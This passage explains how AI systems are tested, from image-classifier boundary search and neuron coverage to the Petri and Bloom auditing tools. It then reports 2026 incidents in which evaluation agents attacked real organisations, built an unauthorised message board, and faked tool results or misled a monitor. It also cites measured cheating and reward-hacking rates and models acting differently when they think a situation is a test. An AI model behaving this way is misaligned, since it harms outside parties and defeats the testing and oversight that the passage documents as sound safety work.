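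The researchers also searched for roads on which a simulated car would leave its lane. They found 142 such roads for a well-trained driving system, but only one complied with American guidelines on how sharply a road may bend. For a poorly trained system, they found 229, of which 56 complied. A developer can act on the failures on those 56 roads, whereas the roads that break the guidelines might never exist.

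A search of this kind could find how much smudging makes a passport checker reject a genuine passport, but it could easily miss that the checker accepts a photograph of a cat. DeepJanus looks for places where the answer changes, and in the toy model with $b = 4$ and $w_1 = 0$, the score stays at 0.982 however little the photograph resembles a document. A tester could instead search for the image least like a passport that the checker still accepts. That search might soon find a blank wall or a cat, but someone has to think of running it and find a way to measure "least like a passport".

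### Are the generated images valid?

Automatically generated images are often useless as tests. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validity checks and 220 human assessors. The automatic checks classed 84% of the generated inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as belonging to the task. Some of the valid inputs no longer matched the generator's labels, so a classifier that disagreed with the label could be right.

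DeepJanus also needs a simple description of the inputs, such as curves for digits, and nobody has one for ordinary photographs. Newer programs use image generators instead. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, which mixes two images inside a generator. If the classifier's second choice for a car is "truck", Mimicry blends features of a truck into the car until the two classes get similar scores. It can mix shape, texture and colour in different proportions.

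About 20 people per image collection then selected every class they recognised in the generated images. In the table, "valid" means they recognised at least one class, and "original" means they recognised the class the image started from.

| Images | Mimicry, valid | Mimicry, original | DeepJanus, valid | DeepJanus, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 46% | 83% | 69% |
| Clothing | 94% | 42% | 82% | 27% |
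| House numbers | 87% | 24% | 79% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 47% | – | – |
| ImageNet, ten kinds of fish and bird | 71% | 19% | – | – |

Mimicry's images were valid more often, but it took about 79 seconds per digit, compared with about four for DeepJanus. It is designed to produce ambiguous images, so some can be expected to no longer show the original class. But the original animal was recognised in only 19% of ratings, so a tester has to look at the image before treating a changed answer as a mistake.

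*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, HyNeA, that aims to keep the original content recognisable. HyNeA creates an image from random noise, then adjusts a small additional network, which steers the image generator, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. It needs no examples of similar failures. It found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in about the same time, and people rated its images up to 90% more realistic.

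For a passport checker, however, filtering out invalid images can remove the most important tests. A validity check that accepts only images that look like passports will discard every photo of a cat. Such a filter makes sense for a digit classifier that will only receive digits, but travellers can hold anything in front of a passport checker's camera. Its testers need to accept any realistic photograph as valid and decide separately what the right answer is.

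### Counting active neurons

A coverage-guided fuzzer also needs to know when an input has reached something new. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, the small units that make up a network. The neuron coverage of a set of tests $T$ is the share of the network's neurons $N$ whose output $a_n$ exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

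*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares measuring which neurons the tests have activated to counting which statements of an ordinary program they have run. DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made several networks disagree. Its developers showed that the neuron measure distinguished between sets of tests better than ordinary code coverage did. The full set of 10,000 standard test images of digits activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks.

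Critics soon objected that high coverage could be too easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports finding unusual failures even after coverage reached 100%. Both sets of figures can be right, because coverage depends on the network and falls as the threshold rises. Because coverage changes this much with its settings, testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

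In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found that increasing neuron coverage could make a set of tests detect fewer faults and make its inputs less natural.

If we treat the toy model's two features as neurons, a single forged passport activates both, because it looks like a document and shows signs of forgery. Coverage is then 100%. The cat activates neither, so it adds no coverage and a search guided by neuron coverage would discard it.

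Researchers have since proposed measures based on more than whether each neuron was active. Kim, Feldt and Yoo's "surprise adequacy" (2019) measures how much an input differs from the training data. It would probably keep the cat if the network computes something like the document feature. Like the detectors for unfamiliar inputs, it can miss differences that the network's features don't capture. Researchers still disagree about coverage, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews one of the newer measures.

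### Language models that audit other language models

Developers now use a language model to invent tests for failures in conversation, because a search for these failures can't work by moving points on a curve. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, describes an auditor model that runs the test, a target model that takes it and a judge model that scores it.

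A person writes a seed, a short description of a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. The auditor invents the details and then plays the user, for up to 30 turns by default. If the target tries to use a tool, such as one that opens a file, the auditor makes up the result. When one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. The judge then reads the whole conversation, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, such as flattery or deception, and cites the messages that support each score.

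Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors tried each seed on every target, which gave 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both new at the time, did best overall. Grok 4 had an elevated score for deceiving users. Researchers who read its conversations found that the model often did things nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when asked. In an earlier run, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), several models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the simulated organisation they worked for.

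Scores like these are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. For example, adding more seeds about deception will probably raise the average deception score.

A sister tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one chosen behaviour in more depth. One model studies a description of the behaviour and writes many scenarios that might provoke it. Another plays them out with the target, and a judge scores the results. The main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. To test Bloom, the researchers secretly instructed models to show ten unusual habits. For nine of the habits, Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instructions. The tenth was self-promotion, which the models showed just as often without being told to.

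Petri 3.0 combines the two tools. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) dates this version to May 2026. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. An add-on called Dish lets testers run the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

Tests should be realistic because many models can tell when they are being tested and may then behave better. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which together nearly halved the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested. But the changes also made some temptations so subtle that the models being tested overlooked them.

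Testers can also start from real material, as fuzzers often start from real files. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took recorded programming sessions and let an auditor continue them. When a judge compared these continuations with other real sessions, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. In the same kind of comparison, it picked the original sessions 43% of the time and audits invented from scratch only 29% of the time.

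### How reliable are the audit scores?

Language models make mistakes as judges, so Gupta and colleagues compared their scores with human scores on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The next best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. Agreement may be worse for other behaviours, because the sample was small and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

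*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three judges that agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can also decline to give a rating. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had two models rate how auditors behaved in 893 audits. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them, mostly about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological and nuclear topics, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined nine. A tester using only Claude Opus 5 would have been missing ratings in some of the most dangerous areas.

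The auditor affects the result even more. Slater and colleagues studied reward hacking, here meaning the use of an unintended workaround to complete an impossible programming task. Giving some auditors a real software project to draw on lowered one target's average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving others records of how the target had behaved on a related test raised the score in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

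The records themselves explained little of that increase, since most of it also appeared when the auditor received only a summary of the related test. The summary may have suggested ways to provoke the behaviour. With a different description of reward hacking, the records had no such effect. So a low score may mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor didn't find a good way to provoke the behaviour.

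### What people notice

Exploratory testing, in which each result suggests the next test, is the human version of this kind of search. Suppose a tester shows a passport checker a library card, and the checker takes unusually long to reject it. The delay breaks no rule, but the tester may wonder why it happened and try a card with a larger portrait. A person can test far fewer inputs than a program, but can react to something odd without having defined it beforehand. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reacted this way to the flattering version of GPT-4o.

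*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compared automated auditing with and without a person. Anthropic trained three models to openly sabotage its work and added two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds, but its summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours with the results and classified all five correctly.

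The researcher did this mainly by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The judge had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid it. Suppose 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 and the others average 2. The overall average is only 2.08, but sorting the conversations by score puts those 20 at the top. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models did. All three saboteurs' average scores would have stood out against a released model's.

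This test involved one researcher and five models, and the saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. It still suggests that it makes sense for programs to produce and sort the conversations and for people to read the most suspicious ones.

### Do different searchers miss different failures?

The main objection to automated search is that it can find only what its scoring rule detects. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes misses wrong answers, and DeepJanus misses answers that should change but don't. A Petri judge can likewise give a troubling conversation low scores because the problem fits none of its categories.

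Using several search agents may uncover more failures than using one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. If a second agent also found seven, the two together would find about nine on average if their misses were unrelated, but only seven if they missed the same three.

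There is some evidence that the models used to search for failures have different weaknesses, so using more than one may help. Gupta and colleagues gave several models the same scenarios to play out. For one planted habit, GPT-5 produced a difference of only about one point between the altered model and the normal one, while the others produced about six. But GPT-5 was better than Claude Opus 4.1 at simulating technical environments such as programming tasks.

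Repeating a search with the same agent can improve the results. Another of Anthropic's agents, tasked with discovering a model's hidden goal, succeeded in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many separate attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

Adding more searchers mainly widens the range of situations in which the target is tested. If one judge scores all their conversations, any failure it misses goes undetected, and judges from different companies may still miss some of the same failures. Broad scoring categories can reduce this problem. In the sabotage study, one of the most useful scores was for "bizarre" behaviour, which requires no description of the particular failure. However, broad categories also mean that a person has to read more conversations that turn out to be harmless.

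People also still choose most of the starting points, or seeds. Anthropic reports that its researchers spend most of their seed-writing time thinking up behaviours and situations, partly by studying real incidents and talking to colleagues. The auditor can turn a seed into a conversation that nobody foresaw, but a topic missing from all the seeds may never come up.

It is hard to measure how many unimagined failures remain. Researchers can count how many planted behaviours a search finds, but somebody had to imagine those behaviours to plant them. A search that finds nine out of ten planted behaviours may do much worse on kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

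## What changes when the system acts on its own over many steps?

Suppose a passport office uses an AI agent to handle renewals. The agent chooses its own actions as it works. It can open an application, run the passport checker on the photograph, look up the applicant's previous passport, approve the renewal, refer the case to an officer and write to the applicant. The passport checker turns one photograph into one score, but the agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at the result.

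A tester can't list the agent's inputs beforehand, because most of them depend on its own earlier actions. If it writes to an applicant, the reply becomes a new input. If it deletes a file, later steps can't use it. The number of possible sequences of actions also grows quickly with the number of steps. With five tools to choose from at each of ten steps, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences.

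An agent can also reach a correct result by unacceptable means. Suppose the passport checker keeps rejecting a worn but genuine passport, so the agent attaches another applicant's successful check instead. The applicant was entitled to the renewal, so the final record is correct. A test that checks only that record will pass, even though the same shortcut could let the next applicant through with a forged passport.

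### Why agents are hard to test

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that testers should examine an agent's trajectory, the full record of its written reasoning, its actions and their results. They list seven difficulties, two of which also affect simpler systems. Many different replies may be acceptable, so the oracle problem remains. The agent may act differently each time, so a developer may not know from one failed test whether the cause was a fault, chance or a temporary problem with a tool.

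The other five come from the way agents work and the tools available to test them:

- Developers can record trajectories, but they rarely turn what they notice there into automatic tests.
- Only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, privacy, speed or coping with a tool that stops responding.
- A test of the whole task needs a realistic environment and a way to check side effects, such as changed records.
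- No accepted measure shows how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests has covered.
- Common testing software has no built-in support for checking trajectories or comparing repeated runs.

Long tasks also give mistakes time to spread. Huo and colleagues note that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve a reported problem in a software project, and that an early misunderstanding may become visible only at the end. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 67% chance of completing 40 steps without a mistake. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often they succeed.

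### Checking the route as well as the result

Suppose a passport renewal should be approved. The office requires the agent to check the document and compare the applicant with the previous passport before approving it, and forbids the agent from opening other people's files. The table shows four ways the agent might reach the right decision.

| What the agent does | Final record | Required steps | Forbidden actions | Verdict |
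|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the document, compares the applicant, approves | Right | Complete | None | Pass |
| Compares the applicant, asks for a sharper photograph, checks the document, approves | Right | Complete | None | Pass |
| Compares the applicant, gets no answer from the document check, approves anyway | Right | One missing | None | Fail |
| Completes both checks, opens a neighbour's file, approves | Right | Complete | One | Fail |

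A test of the final record would pass all four. A test that required the exact steps in the first row would wrongly fail the second. The tester therefore needs to specify which steps matter and let the agent vary the rest.

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) describes a method that finds the required steps automatically by merging two to ten successful runs into a diagram of possible routes. A step counts as essential if every route to the end passes through it. For an agent that opens a program and searches some files, the program's main window is essential, but a loading screen that appears in only some runs is not. A new run passes if it contains all the essential steps in the right order and ends in the right place.

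The researchers gave the program three successful runs and tested it on 25 others, 14 of which had failed. It judged all 25 correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate. This was an easy test, because the product faults all came from leaving out the software extension under test. The program was less reliable at explaining failures, correctly attributing eight of the 11 product faults but only one of the three mistakes by the agent.

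This method ignores extra steps, so it would pass the agent that opened a neighbour's file. Testers also need rules that a program can check on every run, such as "never approve a renewal without a completed document check" or "never change the checker's threshold".

The office can go further and block every action it has not explicitly allowed, much as the conventional checker refuses everything its other rules don't cover. Testers can then check that the block works. But an agent can still do harm with permitted actions. For example, it may need permission to write to applicants, and could then send one applicant's details to another.

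### Repeating every scenario

One successful run doesn't show that an agent will succeed again. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of $k$ runs is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) of succeeding in eight runs in a row. If it handles eight renewals a day, it will fail at least once on more than half of days. It would need to succeed in about 98.7% of runs to complete all eight renewals on 90% of days. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is almost 100%, so a developer who reports only the best attempt can make the same agent look nearly perfect.

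An average of 90% can also describe two agents that behave very differently. Suppose testers run each agent through 100 scenarios eight times. The first has a 90% chance of success on every run, so it succeeds all eight times in about 43 scenarios. The second always succeeds in 90 scenarios and always fails in the other ten. The second agent is easier to use safely, because the office can send the ten difficult kinds of case to an officer. Testers can tell the two apart only by repeating each scenario and recording its results separately.

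Each repetition has to start from the same situation, including the same files and records. Otherwise the agent may find work that it finished in an earlier run. A similar error occurred in one benchmark, where the scoring program compared the reference solution with itself because nobody had restored the database. If a rule must never be broken, a good average across runs isn't enough. One approval without a document check is a failure even if the other seven runs were fine.

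### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, and published a detailed assessment of the cases in September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

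The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. The testers assumed that the exercises had no internet connection, and the instructions said so, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. The instructions also didn't state which systems the agents were allowed to attack. Seven runs, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, led to attacks on outsiders.

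| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Entered one outside system and stopped after recognising that it was real | At first a copy of the internet, later real |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target; in one run it copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
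| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to examine them. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another configuration mistake prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run.

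In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it decided that it had relied too heavily on those statements. It now attributes the attacks to two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

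The incident at OpenAI involved many more agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must attack a practice program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

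A second assumption was that each task had a solution, but the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be attacked in the intended way. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group.

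The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their trajectories and reject answers obtained by cheating. They had worked out the hidden answers early on, and the scorer would have accepted them because OpenAI had not included such a check. Much of the agents' later effort, including the attack, went into getting around the check they had assumed was there.

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and expect that others remain.

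### When the record of the route is misleading

Both investigations exposed weaknesses in checks of the steps an agent took. METR found that agents had made a tool return a false result in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so the record didn't show what had happened. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A passport office should therefore keep its record of an agent's actions where the agent can't change it.

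An accurate record can also persuade a monitor not to flag an agent's actions. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a language model that monitors agents for dangerous behaviour, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. But removing the reasoning isn't always better. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused.

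### Faulty tests or faulty models?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reads these incidents as failures by the testers to contain their agents. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The instructions were wrong about internet access, some tasks had no legitimate solution, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

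The other reading is that the models should have behaved better despite these mistakes. Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. So while pursuing its task, the model mostly missed signs it was able to recognise.

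Clearer instructions would have helped, though probably not enough. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. It kept interacting with the real company's system in about 69% of replays, but in 23% when a notice on that system prohibited access, and in none when the instructions prohibited it.

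Different models behaved differently in the same kind of faulty test. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment, because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the environment alone can't explain the difference between the models.

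Training probably explains part of it. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them because employees found it more useful and safety tests showed little difference between the two. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, more training on exercises of this kind reduced biased reasoning.

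A separate incident also counts against blaming only the test set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

The two readings are compatible, because the test set-up explains how the agents could reach outsiders and the models' behaviour explains why they attacked them. If a company repaired only the test environment, its model might still act the same way wherever it has legitimate internet access. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined an impossible task with mixed signs of simulation and reality. As with the cat in front of the passport checker, the testers had not thought to include this situation.

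### How often do agents cheat?

AISI has measured a milder version of this behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that achieves the goal through an unintended shortcut. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the computer that runs the test. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

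The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat in some runs, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the language model it used to find the attempts may have missed some. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than others.

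When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. One exercise was accidentally impossible, and the model working on it tried to get into AISI's own test systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert, but it failed and did no damage.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had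 to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ greatly between models from the same company. As with error rates for forged documents, a low average can hide a scenario in which the agent always cheats.

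A low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The results don't contradict each other, because the two tests measure different behaviour and the newer version may also have improved.

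Some of these measurements depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this by planting shortcuts in its tasks and having a program detect when an agent uses them. The count is more reliable, but it can miss other shortcuts.

Testing agents one at a time can also underestimate how often they cheat when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The rate fell to 34% among agents that had seen an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A passport office that runs many agents with shared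 notes should therefore test them together, including with an example of cheating already in the notes.

### When a model recognises a test

A cheating rate measured in a test predicts behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Developers train models in many artificial environments, where actions affect scores but not real people, so a model may learn to respond to signs that it is in one. The test makes the model look safer than it is if the model behaves better because it expects someone to check its work, but may make it look more dangerous than it is if the model takes more risks because it expects that nobody will really be harmed.

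Anthropic found evidence of the second effect. In its simulated exercises, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they treated the situation as fake in some way in their written reasoning. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but described the people as bots or actors. The newer models reached such conclusions less often, and when they did, they were less likely to do harm.

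In these exercises, the models were right that the environment was simulated. This makes the results hard to interpret, because the same models might have stopped if real people had been at risk. But they might also have continued, since Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation in the original incident. A model that behaves safely whenever it recognises a real situation is still dangerous if it often fails to recognise one.

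There was weaker evidence that the expected audience affects a model's answers. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask about possible harm to real systems, 13% of the model's answers acknowledged it. The figure rose to 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. These figures measure the model's answers rather than its actions, but they suggest that answers given to a tester may differ from those given elsewhere.

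To test whether an agent acts differently when a situation seems real, testers can change only the signs that it is real and compare the agent's actions. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its harmful package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued to act outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, whichever signs it received. A tester who looked only at the model's statements would have wrongly expected its behaviour to improve.

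Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

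## How much can a run of passed tests prove?

Suppose testers show a passport checker 1,000 forged passports and it rejects them all. They have measured a false accept rate of 0%, but the true rate is probably higher. They can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

If the checker accepts each forgery with probability $p$ and the tests are independent, it rejects all $n$ forgeries with probability $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

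$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln(1-p) = \frac{\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{-3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three. For 1,000 rejected forgeries, it gives an upper limit of 0.3% with 95% confidence. This means that a checker with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%.

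| Tests | Upper limit if none fail | Upper limit if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.047% |

If the checker accepts one forgery, the developer may repair the checker and run that test again. A pass doesn't restore the 0.3% limit, because the repaired checker is a different program and the developer used that forgery to repair it.

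The limit applies only if forgeries arrive in the same mix as in the tests. Suppose the 1,000 forgeries were 20 kinds with 50 samples each. For any one kind, the limit is 5.8%. A checker that accepted 5.8% of one kind and none of the others would have an overall rate of 0.29%, within the limit for the whole set. This is why the FIDO Alliance's draft certification plan also limits false accepts for each species of fake. If the testers want 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once, each limit rises to about 11%. The tests give no limit for a kind that wasn't sampled, and the checker might accept every forgery of that kind.

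The tests may also be less independent than they look. If the testers made one forgery of each kind and photographed it 50 times, the checker might treat all 50 photographs of a forgery alike. In the worst case, the testers have only 20 independent tests, which give a limit of 13.9%.

### How long would it take to show that failure is very rare?

A limit of 0.3% may be good enough for a border gate with an officer nearby, but not for an aircraft's flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years on average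 to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether fixing bugs during testing would shorten the time needed. In one experiment, the share of inputs on which a program failed fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures less often.

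Running tests faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A passport checker can process photographs quickly, but testers first have to collect enough varied photographs with reliable labels.

Another idea is to combine two systems. If each fails once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 10 billion uses. But Butler and Finelli argue that researchers can't confirm by experiment that the failures are independent at such low rates, because the tests would take as long as testing the combined system directly.

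Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

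without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. According to Kalra and Paddock, this requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. The better the cars are, the more miles the estimate needs.

Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

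### A good safety record and a closed freeway lane

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven far enough to measure its rate of injury-causing crashes well. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. The company adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

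An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the general conclusion. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

The 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they don't show that the cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation assumed no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths because it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful one.

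In the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Federal records described in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* list 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed. Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and recalled the software in June. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), it resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July and planned to add other cities.

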